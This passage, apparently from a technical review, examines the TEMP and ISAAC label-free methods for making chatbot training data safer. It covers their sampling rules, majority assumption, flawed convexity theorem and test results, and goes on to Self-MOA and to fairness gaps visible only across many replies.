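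That version is also ambiguous. Its algorithm puts shares in the exponent, as above, but one of its equations puts cluster sizes there. With 100 replies in the first group, the two largest clusters have sizes 60 and 25. At that temperature, the largest would be $e^{275}$ times as likely as the second, so softmax would effectively always choose it.

Researchers more often sharpen a set of probabilities by raising them to a power. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, a method for training image classifiers with few labels, used

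$$\text{Sharpen}(p, T)_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

with $T = 0.5$, which squares each probability before rescaling. The table compares the chance of an unsafe reply under each rule.

| Rule | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 15% | 45% |
| Softmax, TEMP's printed formula, $t = 0.2$ | 11% | 53% |
| Softmax, ISAAC's formula, $t = 0.2$ | 3% | 75% |
| Squared shares | 3% | 55% |
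| Winner-take-all | 0% | 100% |

Squaring works as well as ISAAC's softmax in the first group and does much less harm in the second, because it gives a candidate with a narrow lead only a modest advantage. Two invented groups aren't enough to show which rule is better on a real corpus, but they suggest that squaring is worth testing.

### Several targets, drawn again at each stage

With $M$ pseudo-labels for each example, the training loss is the average over all of them:

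$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_i \sum_{l=1}^{M} \log p_\theta\big(r^{p}_{i,l} \mid \cdot\big)$$

Here $r^{p}_{i,l}$ is the $l$-th pseudo-label for example $i$, and the dot stands for the model's input. Liang and colleagues hope that a model trained towards several targets will produce a general reply between them, even if that reply isn't in the corpus.

All the targets are drawn from the same probabilities, so the expected loss is the same for one target as for ten, but using more targets reduces the influence of luck. In the first group, a single draw is unsafe 3% of the time, which leaves the model with only a bad reply to learn from. With three draws, at least two are unsafe in only 0.3% of cases. In the second group, a single draw is unsafe 75% of the time, and at least two of three are unsafe in about 85% of cases, so extra targets make an unsafe majority more likely there.

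A reply halfway between several others can easily be vague. The TEMP paper prints seven of its rewrites of casual replies, and six begin with "I'm not sure". This may be partly because a small model wrote them.

Both methods also divide training into stages and draw new targets at the start of each one, which Liang and colleagues call tempering training. The model sees different replies to the same context and is less likely to memorise any of them. In TEMP's version, the temperature is multiplied by a fixed ratio at each stage. If the ratio is below 1, the early stages offer more variety and the later ones concentrate on the largest cluster. With ISAAC's formula, the chance of an unsafe target in the two groups would change like this:

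| Temperature | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 92% |

At the two higher temperatures, the targets in the first group are unsafe more often than the original replies, 15% of which were unsafe. A developer who starts with a high temperature for variety could therefore train the model, in the first stages, on more offensive replies than the corpus contained.

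### A rephraser or the chatbot itself

TEMP trains a rephraser, a separate model that takes an existing reply and writes a safer one. Liang and colleagues used T5-small, a language model from Google. A developer can run the rephraser over a corpus before training a chatbot on it, or over a chatbot's replies while people use the chatbot. The second option also works for a commercial model whose parameters the developer can't change.

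ISAAC can train a rephraser too, or it can fine-tune the chatbot directly on the pseudo-labels, which is a form of baked-in safety.

In TEMP's loss, the context affects which targets the rephraser is trained on, but the rephraser's only input is the original reply. If "I agree" appears once after a slur and once after praise for a restaurant, the rephraser gets the same input both times and can't treat the two differently, although only the first needs rewriting. ISAAC's loss for several targets includes the context as well as the reply, so its rephraser can treat them differently.

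### The majority assumption

The approach depends on the large clusters being safe. Liang and colleagues express this condition by comparing two lists of numbers. List $A$ dominates list $B$, written $A \succ B$, if $A has at least as many entries as $B$ and, with both sorted from largest to smallest, each entry of $B$ is smaller than the entry of $A$ in the same position. The majority assumption is that, in every group, the shares of the safe clusters dominate those of the unsafe ones.

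The first of the two groups above meets the condition, since 0.60 is larger than 0.10 and 0.25 is larger than 0.05. The second does not, because its largest unsafe cluster (0.45) is larger than its largest safe one (0.35). A majority of safe replies is therefore not enough, because the largest cluster must also be safe. This is harder to satisfy if people are polite in many ways but rude in only a few.

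To support the assumption, Liang and colleagues cite two studies of social media. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, estimated that 0.1% to 3% of tweets were abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024), in *The Constant in HATE*, collected 1.5 million Reddit comments in six languages and also described toxic comments as rare. But when native speakers labelled random samples of these comments, they found 13 toxic comments among 253 in German (5%), 33 among 221 in English (15%) and 120 among 300 in Turkish (40%). The definition of toxicity was broad and included propaganda.

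Low rates across a whole platform are weak support for the assumption, because it has to hold within each group of similar contexts. Grouping by context makes the borrowed replies relevant, but it also gathers the offensive ones together. If 3% of a million replies are offensive, and all 30,000 of them answer messages from a set of 60,000 hostile ones with one reply each, then half the replies in those groups are offensive. Tufa and colleagues' main finding is that toxicity depends strongly on the topic, with politics and world news among the worst.

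The best evidence on replies to offensive messages comes from *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021), in which crowdworkers labelled 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because a classifier had flagged the last comment. People agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones. The researchers suspect that users who disagree with an offensive comment tend not to answer it. Of the replies that agreed with an offensive comment, 90.7% were also labelled offensive.

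Baheti and colleagues used classifiers instead of people to label another sample of 500 offensive threads. The classifiers labelled 29.8% of users' replies as offensive and 21.0% as agreeing, though the stance classifier tended to miss agreement. On those figures, most replies would still be safe. But replies that agree are often short and similar, so a clustering algorithm could put most of them in one cluster. If that cluster held 21% of the replies and no cluster of safe replies held more than 15%, ISAAC would favour agreement with the offensive comment.

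Liang and colleagues report more encouraging signs from their own data. They plotted the clusters in eight groups, four of which had mostly unsafe replies. Even in those four, they found that the largest cluster was generally safer than the others. Eight plots are too few to show how often this happens, and both papers acknowledge that the method can fail where unsafe replies dominate.

### The convexity theorem and where it fails

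The second theorem in both papers is that, under the majority assumption, any convex sampling function makes an unsafe draw less likely than before. A function is convex if its slope keeps rising, so each increase in a cluster's share adds more weight than the last. The exponential in the softmax and the squaring function are both convex.

The theorem is false as stated. Neither paper gives a counterexample, but small ones are easy to check by hand. Take one safe cluster with a share of 0.9 and one unsafe cluster with 0.1, which satisfies the majority assumption. Softmax at a temperature of 1 gives the unsafe cluster a probability of

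$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.9} + e^{0.1}} = \frac{1.105}{2.460 + 1.105} = 0.31$$

The chance of an unsafe reply has risen from 10% to 31%. ISAAC's coefficient makes no difference, because $s$ is always 1 when there are only two clusters of unequal size.

Because shares lie between 0 and 1, softmax at a temperature of 1 can make one cluster at most $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as another. The original ratio here was 9 to 1, so softmax makes the probabilities more equal than they were. A lower temperature solves this problem in this group. The unsafe probability is less than 10% at temperatures below about 0.36, and 1.8% at 0.2.

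Softmax is arguably not strictly convex after the probabilities have been scaled to add up to 1, because its slope begins to fall once a cluster's probability passes one half. Reading the theorem that way would exclude the function that Liang and colleagues use, and the theorem would still fail. If three safe clusters have a probability of 0.30 each and three equal unsafe clusters share the remaining 0.1, no probability comes near one half, yet the chance of an unsafe reply rises from 10% to 43%.

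Squaring never evens out the shares, but it can also fail. Consider a safe cluster of 0.31, an unsafe cluster of 0.30, and 39 safe clusters of 0.01 each. The majority assumption holds, and 70% of the replies are safe. After squaring, the unsafe probability is

$$\frac{0.30^2}{0.31^2 + 0.30^2 + 39 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{0.0900}{0.1900} = 0.47$$

It rises from 30% to 47% because the 39 small clusters, which held more than half of the safe replies, lose nearly all their weight. In its proof, the TEMP paper wrongly concludes from convexity that every safe cluster gains probability and every unsafe one loses it.

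The correct condition depends on the weight of each reply. If the sampling function gives a cluster with share $d$ the weight $f(d)$, each reply in it has weight proportional to $f(d)/d$. An unsafe draw becomes less likely exactly when the average of $f(d)/d$ is lower over the unsafe replies than over the safe ones. For squaring, $f(d)/d$ is $d$, the share of the reply's cluster. In the last example, this averages 0.30 for unsafe replies and 0.14 for safe ones, so squaring makes an unsafe draw more likely.

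ISAAC's softmax at a temperature of 0.2 lowers the unsafe probability in that example from 30% to 18%. But the algorithm drops small clusters before it calculates $s$. If it kept only the two largest clusters, $s$ would be 1 and the unsafe probability would be nearly one half. The number of clusters kept can therefore matter as much as the temperature.

Winner-take-all does satisfy the claim, because under the majority assumption the largest cluster is safe and the chance of an unsafe draw falls to zero. This requires every cluster to be entirely safe or entirely unsafe, as the theorem supposes. But a clustering algorithm may well put "Restart the router" and "Restart the router, you idiot" together, since they mean nearly the same thing. If 5% of the largest cluster in the first group were such insults, winner-take-all would draw an insult 5% of the time.

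### When the majority is wrong

Majority votes have caused similar trouble in test-time reinforcement learning, where a model answers the same question many times and trains on its most frequent answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. The answer the model is most likely to give may be wrong, or a wrong answer may win the vote by chance in a small sample.

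More data reduces only the second problem. Suppose 30% of all possible replies to some kind of context belong to the main safe cluster and 25% to an unsafe one. In a sample of 150 neighbours, the unsafe cluster will be larger about 19% of the time. With 1,500 neighbours this happens less than 1% of the time, but the extra neighbours will have less similar contexts. If the unsafe cluster really is the larger one, a bigger sample makes the method more likely to choose it.

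*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in test-time training, in which rewarding a popular wrong answer makes the model give it more often and so increases its share of the next vote. TEMP and ISAAC avoid this loop within a training run because they draw every stage's targets from the same corpus. It could still arise if a developer later added the chatbot's own conversations to the corpus and ran the method again.

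*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting the most frequent answer as a label only when the answers are concentrated and the winner is well ahead, and otherwise giving no positive label. This is almost the opposite of ISAAC's coefficient, which sharpens most when the lead is narrow. A similar rule for dialogue might require the largest cluster to hold at least half the replies. Only the first of the two groups would pass. For the second, the developer could delete the example, use a template or ask a person. The rule would not help where a clear majority of people gave an offensive reply.

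### Removing flagged replies first

TEMP also has a variant for developers who already have a safety classifier. Before forming the groups, it removes every reply that the classifier flags, then trains the rephraser on the rest. The developer can apply the rephraser only to flagged replies, which avoids replacing good replies with common ones.

The filter can reverse the result in the second group. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, like the detector in the earlier example of a million replies. The unsafe cluster shrinks from 0.45 to 0.09 of the original group, while the safe clusters shrink only to 0.33 and 0.19. The three clusters then make up 0.15, 0.54 and 0.31 of the remaining replies. The largest cluster is now safe, so softmax at a temperature of 0.2 draws an unsafe reply 3% of the time instead of 75%. A random draw after filtering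 would pick an unsafe reply 15% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the classifier's misses are spread evenly. But the replies in a cluster are similar, so a classifier that misses one may miss nearly all of them. A classifier that is given replies without their contexts would pass a whole cluster of "I agree" after a slur, and that cluster would still be the largest in its group. The variant therefore works best with a classifier that is also given the context, but such a classifier needs the safety labels that TEMP was meant to avoid.

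## How well the clustering methods work in tests

Liang and colleagues tested TEMP on DiaSafety, whose unsafe replies are harmless out of context. They also tested it on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking hotels, trains and restaurants, after planting insults in it. The 2025 paper on ISAAC describes a revised algorithm and a different batch size, but it reprints nearly all of these results to the last decimal place. Its only new tests are on large language models. The reprinted results are best read as results for TEMP, and they don't show whether ISAAC's changes to the sampling made any difference.

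### Rewriting unsafe replies without labels

One test used the 501 unsafe replies in DiaSafety's test set. TEMP rewrote every reply with its rephraser, trained on data in which 4%, 10% or 30% of replies were unsafe. The pipelines replaced each reply their detector flagged with a template. The table shows the share of the 501 replies that were safe afterwards.

| Method | Safe | Entropy | Backward perplexity |
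|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 0% | 8.65 | 82.3 |
| Random replacement | 52.3% | 7.05 | 84.0 |
| Detoxify and template | 45.7% | 7.68 | 82.8 |
| Perspective API and template | 54.1% | 7.62 | 82.9 |
| BBF and template | 55.5% | 7.42 | 83.0 |
| BAD and template | 51.9% | 7.47 | 83.0 |
| TEMP, 4% unsafe | 78.2% | 4.58 | 84.7 |
| TEMP, 4% unsafe, no adaptive sharpening | 50.3% | 5.38 | 84.0 |
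| TEMP, 4% unsafe, looser clusters | 29.7% | 8.10 | 83.3 |
| TEMP, 10% unsafe | 61.9% | 5.12 | 85.0 |
| TEMP, 30% unsafe | 43.7% | 5.95 | 84.8 |

When 4% of the data was unsafe, TEMP made 392 replies safe, 114 more than the best pipeline. When 30% was unsafe, it did worse than every pipeline and worse than random replacement. TEMP therefore looks promising for polite crowdsourced chat, where offensive replies are about as rare as in the 4% data, but much less promising for forum data. A developer without safety labels also cannot directly tell whether their data is closer to 4% or 30% unsafe.

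The random baseline may have used much less clean data than TEMP did. DiaSafety as a whole is 55% safe, and random replacement leaves that share unchanged on average, so the baseline's score of 52.3% is about what random draws from the whole dataset would produce. The version of TEMP without adaptive sharpening is a better comparison, because it used the same 4% data. Sharpening raised the score from 50.3% to 78.2%.

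Without sharpening, half of the rewritten replies were unsafe, although only 4% of the training replies were. Those unsafe training replies alone are unlikely to explain so many failures. A more likely cause is that TEMP's rephraser doesn't receive the context, and better sampling would not fix that.

The result also depends heavily on the clustering threshold. Raising it from 0.22 to 0.42 merged more replies into the same clusters and cut the safety score to 29.7%. Entropy stayed close to that of the original replies, possibly because the rephraser left many of them almost unchanged. Choosing a good threshold probably requires some labelled examples, even though the algorithm uses none.

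TEMP was meant to give more varied replies than a template, but in this test its entropy was far lower than the pipelines'. The pipelines missed about half of the replies, and much of their variety comes from these unsafe replies, which they left unchanged. It is fairer to compare TEMP with a single repeated sentence. If the entropies are in bits, repeating Xu and colleagues' 17-word apology 501 times would score about 4, not far below TEMP's 4.58.

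The paper's printed rewrites are just as repetitive. Four begin "I'm not sure, but I do know that", and two of those are identical. One kindly tells a user who calls himself a loser that he is a good person. The two identical rewrites continue with "it is a good idea to get it done", which answers neither user's message. One of those messages is about suicide, and this reply to it could do real harm.

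Backward perplexity was slightly higher for TEMP than for random replacement, meaning that what the user had said was slightly harder to predict from TEMP's rewrites. In this test, the method didn't produce the context-aware replies it was designed for.

### How reliable the safety scores are

For replies already in DiaSafety, Liang and colleagues used the dataset's labels. To judge new replies, they trained a classifier on DiaSafety, which was 80.9% accurate, and had people check the replies it flagged. Liang and colleagues estimate the classifier's error at 1.7%, assuming that it catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. On the full test set of 501 unsafe and 594 safe replies, this gives

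$$\frac{(0.8 \times 501 + 0.2 \times 594) - 501}{1095} = \frac{520 - 501}{1095} = 1.7\%$$

The error is small only because 119 false alarms nearly cancel 100 misses. The human check removes the false alarms but leaves the misses, because nobody reads the replies that the classifier passes. On the same assumptions, the final count would be 401 unsafe replies instead of 501, an error of about 9% that makes the replies look safer than they are.

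If the classifier missed a fifth of TEMP's unsafe rewrites, TEMP's true score would be about 73% instead of 78.2%. The pipelines' scores don't need this correction where the original replies remain, because people labeled those replies. TEMP's lead over BBF would shrink from 23 points to 17, so the classifier's errors probably don't explain the lead.

### What a better detector would change

The choice of detectors matters more. DiaSafety leaves out replies that are offensive on their own, the kind that tools such as Detoxify find most easily. None of the four pipelines used a detector trained on DiaSafety. Sun and colleagues measured BBF's recall on this dataset at 55.9%, almost the same as the safety score of the pipeline that uses it. The two figures would be expected to match if every template counts as safe, because the pipeline then fixes exactly the replies its detector catches.

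On that basis, the two detectors that Sun and colleagues trained on DiaSafety would have scored 82.4% and 85.8%, both above TEMP's best result. Liang and colleagues had trained a similar detector to judge the replies but didn't try it in a pipeline. That detector would have needed labels for this kind of harm, which TEMP does not. The test therefore shows that TEMP can outperform detectors built for a different problem if the training data is clean enough, but it provides little evidence about how well TEMP handles open insults.

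In their test of templates, Liang and colleagues also tried TEMP on all 1,095 examples and on two chatbots' replies. They trained the rephraser on the replies that the detector passed and applied it only to the flagged ones.

| Replies | Detector | Safe before | Safe, template | Safe, TEMP | Entropy, template | Entropy, TEMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Detoxify | 54.2% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 8.30 | 8.79 |
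| Human | BBF | 54.2% | 79.6% | 77.2% | 8.08 | 8.68 |
| Human | BAD | 54.2% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 8.17 | 8.69 |
| BlenderBot | Detoxify | 54.8% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 4.67 | 6.86 |
| BlenderBot | BBF | 54.8% | 64.0% | 57.9% | 4.29 | 6.79 |
| BlenderBot | BAD | 54.8% | 63.7% | 59.9% | 4.51 | 6.79 |
| DialoGPT | Detoxify | 73.5% | 73.4% | 75.8% | 6.18 | 6.99 |
| DialoGPT | BBF | 73.5% | 73.4% | 76.9% | 5.85 | 6.95 |
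| DialoGPT | BAD | 73.5% | 73.7% | 76.0% | 5.98 | 6.96 |

TEMP's replies were more varied than templates in every comparison, but slightly less safe. For human replies, the gap in safety was 27 replies out of 1,095 with BBF. For BlenderBot, it was as large as 67. BlenderBot's replies averaged only three words, so a rephraser that doesn't see the context had very little information to use.

For DialoGPT, the order was reversed. Templates had almost no effect on safety, and TEMP's result suggests this was because the template itself was unsafe in some contexts. With BBF, rewriting the flagged replies produced 37 more safe replies than before, so BBF must have flagged at least 37 unsafe ones. Templates did not produce the same improvement.

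The safety score also doesn't show how many good replies a pipeline overwrites. In Sun and colleagues' test, BBF wrongly flagged 37% of safe replies, which would be about 220 here. Replacing those with ordinary replies, as TEMP does, is probably less harmful than replacing them with an apology. But improving the detector would have helped more than changing what replaces a flagged reply. The best classifier from the DiaSafety paper would have wrongly flagged about 84 safe replies, and with templates it would have made 93.5% of all replies safe.

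### Planted insults in a booking assistant

The MultiWOZ test measures both safety and lost information. Liang and colleagues inserted offensive words into 4% of the replies in one copy of the training data and 10% in another, then trained booking assistants on each copy. They gave the assistants clean user messages and counted the conversations in which an inserted word appeared. They also measured task success as a percentage. The table compares three assistants with and without TEMP.

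| Assistant | Sampling | Unsafe dialogues, 4% planted | Success | Unsafe dialogues, 10% planted | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLOIST | No TEMP | 0.90% | 71.96 | 13.50% | 69.42 |
| SOLOIST | Random | 0.38% | 71.43 | 13.76% | 67.12 |
| SOLOIST | Softmax | 0.20% | 71.00 | 26.82% | 67.72 |
| SOLOIST | Winner-take-all | 0.28% | 71.52 | 2.48% | 69.16 |
| AuGPT | No TEMP | 0.72% | 71.48 | 16.24% | 68.18 |
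| AuGPT | Softmax | 0.04% | 70.92 | 29.22% | 66.80 |
| AuGPT | Winner-take-all | 0.18% | 71.18 | 4.38% | 67.78 |
| SimpleTOD | No TEMP | 0.70% | 69.90 | 17.30% | 66.98 |
| SimpleTOD | Softmax | 0.00% | 64.07 | 8.46% | 65.28 |
| SimpleTOD | Winner-take-all | 0.00% | 67.96 | 3.04% | 65.62 |

At 4%, winner-take-all sampling cut SOLOIST's unsafe dialogues by 69% and lowered task success by 0.44 points. Random sampling cut them by 58%, a difference of only one dialogue in a thousand. Random draws don't make the targets any safer, so most of the reduction must come from the rephraser. A model that generates probable words will seldom produce an insult that appears in only a few of its targets.

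The results at 10% are better evidence for the sampling method. Random sampling left SOLOIST's rate almost unchanged, while winner-take-all cut it by about 82% and lowered success by only 0.26 points.

Unsafe dialogues from the untreated assistants also increased much faster than the planted insults in their training data. With 2.5 times as many planted insults, SOLOIST had 15 times as many unsafe dialogues. In a separate experiment, assistants trained on data with 1% planted insults produced none. Any cleaning method that reduces the share of insults to that level may therefore provide some of TEMP's benefit at low pollution.

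At 10%, softmax sampling raised SOLOIST's unsafe dialogues by about 98% and AuGPT's by 80%. Both papers mistakenly report AuGPT's change, from 16.24% to 29.22%, as a fall of 80%. They also give its improvement under winner-take-all as 93%, but the correct figure is 73%. The TEMP paper has a larger error for SC-LSTM, an older model that turns an assistant's decisions into sentences. Softmax raised the model's share of unsafe replies from 0.0056% to 1.03%, about 185 times as high, but the table lists this as a rise of 184%.

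#### Why planted insults suit the method

Planting insults makes it easier for winner-take-all to find a safe reply. Suppose "What type of attraction do you want?" occurs 20 times, and two copies receive different insults. TEMP clusters booking replies only if they are identical, so the 18 clean copies form one cluster and the other two each form their own, and winner-take-all will always choose the clean reply.

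The MultiWOZ test uses planted insults, which can follow any request, even a polite one. Real offensive replies, such as "I agree" after a slur, can form large clusters and tend to follow hostile messages. The majority assumption is most likely to fail in these two situations, and the test includes neither.

Softmax can still go wrong in this example, where one safe cluster has a share of 0.90 and two clusters of insults have 0.05 each. At a temperature of 1, softmax raises the chance of drawing an insult from 10% to 46%. At 0.2 the chance would be only 2.8%, but the papers don't give the temperature. Liang and colleagues suggest that the heavily polluted data broke the majority assumption. Their explanation fits this example, which has more unsafe clusters than safe ones.

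#### The missing comparison with templates

Liang and colleagues developed TEMP partly because templates lose information, but they didn't test a template on MultiWOZ. In their tests at 4% pollution, only 0.90% of SOLOIST's dialogues contained a planted insult, so a template would lower success by at most 0.90 points even if it ruined every one of those conversations. A word list could also find every planted insult, though they note that their marker isn't meant to be searched for. Winner-take-all lowered success by about half as much as the 0.90-point worst case but left nearly a third of the unsafe dialogues.

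At 10% pollution, using a template could lower success by up to 13.5 points, so TEMP's loss of 0.26 looks much better. Borrowing replies might be worth the trouble at that level, but a direct comparison is needed to confirm it.

Task success also misses some kinds of wrong information. In one example, an assistant's insulting reply says it has "many options" and asks which area the user prefers. TEMP's rewrite says the assistant has found five hotels, a number that comes from other conversations and that a user would have no reason to doubt.

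#### Several targets and repeated sampling

TEMP trains towards several targets at once and draws new targets at each stage. These two additions to the basic method keep its loss of task success small. Liang and colleagues tested them separately.

| Additions | Success, winner-take-all | Unsafe dialogues | Success, softmax | Unsafe dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.0 | 1.3% | 66.1 | 6.9% |
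| Several targets | 65.6 | 1.0% | 67.9 | 7.8% |
| New targets at each stage | 68.2 | 4.5% | 60.6 | 3.0% |
| Both | 68.4 | 1.6% | 68.0 | 7.1% |

Winner-take-all alone lost a lot of information, but the two additions together recovered 9.4 points of success with little loss of safety. Under softmax, training towards several targets slightly increased the number of unsafe dialogues. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because having more targets raises the chance of drawing an unsafe one.

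The paper also varied the number of targets and stages from one to seven. With five or more targets, the planted insults disappeared. Task success stopped improving after four stages, and using many stages could bring some insults back, which the paper attributes to the model memorising its training examples.

### ISAAC on language models from 2023 and 2024

In the 2025 paper, five then-current language models responded to the contexts of the 501 unsafe DiaSafety replies, and ISAAC's rephraser rewrote their responses.

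| Model | Safe | Safe with ISAAC | Backward perplexity | With ISAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.6% | 84.8% | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Claude | 74.3% | 75.6% | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.5% | 58.1% | 79.2 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 78.6% | 88.6% | 72.6 | 81.5 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 93.6% | 93.6% | 80.9 | 83.8 |

ISAAC raised the safety scores of Llama 3 and Qwen2 by about ten points, but Claude gave only seven more safe replies, and Phi-3's score didn't change. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They still show that a small rephraser could correct some of a much larger model's unsafe answers.

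Backward perplexity rose for all five models, by between 4% and 12%. For Llama 3's rewritten answers it reached 84.1, about the same as for random replacement in the earlier test. Entropy also fell for every model, most for Claude, from 10.61 to 9.18. These results make it hard to accept Liang and colleagues' claim that the loss of information was minimal. The rephraser apparently made the answers safer partly by making them less specific.

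The paper doesn't compare ISAAC with asking the same model to revise its answer, a natural alternative for GPT-4 or Claude, which can read the whole conversation and follow instructions about what to keep.

### Replications and Self-MOA

No independent replication of TEMP or ISAAC appears to have been published. In the 2026 note, Liang links to the code and says that several later works "have echoed similar ideas", but doesn't name them. The retrieval method of Ajayi and colleagues also borrows replies from existing dialogues, but it relies on a safety classifier rather than clusters, so it can't confirm the majority assumption.

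More recent work on weak supervision uses automatic judges instead of the majority. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) describe Self-MOA, a method for training small language models without new human labels. They tested it on four models with one to two billion parameters. To start from a clear baseline, they first removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers.

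Self-MOA then repeats a cycle of attack and repair:

1. One model rewrites known harmful prompts into new ones, and another disguises their intent.
2. The model in training gives several answers to each prompt.
3. Llama Guard 3 scores the answers for safety, and a second model scores them for helpfulness.
4. The program pairs answers with different scores and keeps the prompts that drew harmful, helpful answers for further attacks.
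5. Once it has about 1,000 pairs, the model trains on them, with a weight of 0.99 on safety and 0.01 on helpfulness.

The cycle ran for 15 rounds, with five to eight training stages depending on the model. Saha and colleagues compared the results with those from the same kind of training on PKU-RLHF, a set of about 70,000 human-labeled examples. Self-MOA used between an eleventh and a sixth as much data.

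On prompts designed to draw harmful answers, automatic scoring rated Self-MOA 41.2% safer than the stripped models and 17.1% safer than the models trained on PKU-RLHF. Its answers to those prompts were also rated 9.4% and 6.75% less helpful, respectively. This drop is partly desirable because the scorer counts carrying out a harmful request as helpful. On harmless prompts, Self-MOA was 4.1% less helpful than the stripped models, which is a drawback.

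Human ratings were less favourable. People scored each model's answers to 30 prompts, with only one person rating each answer. The table gives the average safety scores out of 5, where higher is safer.

| Model | Stripped of safety training | Self-MOA | PKU-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.10 | 3.20 | 2.13 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.97 | 3.30 | 3.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.43 | 3.83 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.77 | 3.67 | 3.80 |

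The paper reports that Self-MOA was 7.94% safer than PKU-RLHF on average, but that lead comes from Gemma 2, on which the human-labelled data barely helped. Over the other three models, the two methods were nearly tied at 3.60 and 3.61. Matching human labels with much less data would still be a good result, but 30 prompts per model are too few to establish it.

Self-MOA doesn't clean a dialogue corpus, and most of its tests concern harmful requests rather than insults. It also depends on Llama Guard and can learn that model's biases. Its advantage over TEMP is that it doesn't favor an answer for being popular, so a judge that reads the context could reject one that agrees with a slur.

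## Bias that shows only across many replies

A detector or judge that reads one reply at a time can find insults and some of the biased replies in DiaSafety, where the stereotype is in the reply itself. But it can't find a difference between two sets of replies that are all acceptable. For example, a corpus may contain different replies to women than to men, or to speakers of one dialect than to speakers of another, even if no one would remove any single reply.

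### A gap with no bad replies

"ECE" can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) found that when users asked for project ideas for "ECE", how often ChatGPT chose each meaning varied with the user's name.

| Who asked | Replies about education | Replies about engineering | Flagged |
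|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 women | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 men | 400 | 600 | 0 |

Both readings are reasonable, so there is nothing to flag, yet women got the education reading half as often again as men. A developer can check whether chance explains such a gap with a standard test:

$$z = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{S_A^2/n_A + S_B^2/n_B}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is each group's share of education replies, $n$ is the number of replies, and $S^2$ is the variance, which for a share $p$ is $p(1-p)$. Values of $z$ beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to arise by chance. In this example $z$ is 9.1. With only 25 replies to each group and the same shares, it would be 1.4, so someone who read 50 conversations couldn't tell whether the gap was real.

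A chatbot trained on these replies can widen the gap. If it always picks the most probable reply, it will suggest education to every woman and engineering to every man. Winner-take-all sampling in TEMP or ISAAC could also widen the gap in the training data if it grouped the women's contexts separately from the men's.

Cleaning the data can also create a gap in how the chatbot treats different groups where none existed. Suppose a detector biased against African American English wrongly flags 10% of harmless exchanges in the dialect and 5% of other harmless exchanges. If the developer replaces the flagged replies with a change of subject, the chatbot will learn to change the subject more often when users write in the dialect. Each of these replies will look polite on its own, so the bias will be visible only across many replies.

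### Testing a chatbot with paired contexts

Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, turned this idea into a definition. A chatbot $D$ is fair to groups $A$ and $B$ on a measure $M$ if its replies have the same average score for both:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(D(C_A))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[M(D(C_B))\big]$$

The contexts $C_A$ and $C_B$ are identical except for words such as "he" and "she". The researchers made 300,000 such pairs from Twitter messages and gave them to a chatbot trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. An offence classifier flagged its replies to 36.8% of the male versions and 40.1% of the female ones. The swapped word often refers to someone being discussed, so much of the gap may reflect how the chatbot talks about women rather than how it treats female users.

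When standard words were replaced with African American English ones, such as "this" with "dis", the flag rate rose from 26.1% to 27.1%. For a second chatbot, which chose its replies from a fixed collection, it rose from 12.4% to 16.4%. Replacing single words is a crude imitation of a dialect, and the classifier may have its own bias against replies that contain dialect words.

### Swapping the words for each group

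Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of every training example that contains a listed word, with the word swapped for its counterpart in both the context and the reply. In the ECE example, each woman who got the education reading gains a male double who got it too. Both groups then have 1,000 replies of each kind. In general, if the two groups have $n_A$ and $n_B$ examples and shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, both end up with the share

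$$\frac{n_A p_A + n_B p_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

This works only if a listed word reveals the group. It would not change a corpus in which only the user's name or writing style reveals the group.

Liu and colleagues compared augmentation with a method that changes the model instead of the data. A language model represents each word $w$ as a vector $e_w$, and their method adds a penalty to the loss for the distance between paired words:

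$$L_{\text{reg}} = L + k \sum_{(w, w')} \lVert e_w - e_{w'} \rVert_2$$

The constant $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives results for the gender pairs, with replies to male contexts first and replies to female contexts second.

| Measure | Original | Augmented data | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 36.8% / 40.1% | 35.8% / 37.3% | 23.0% / 23.0% |
| Clearly positive replies | 2.62% / 2.53% | 1.89% / 1.70% | 1.82% / 1.82% |
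| Clearly negative replies | 0.71% / 1.15% | 0.64% / 0.63% | 0.08% / 0.08% |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 21.6 / 35.1 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 / 3.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

Augmentation more than halved the gap in offensive replies, but the remaining gap was still statistically significant. It closed the gap in negative replies but doubled the small gap in positive replies. For the dialect pairs, it removed every significant difference.

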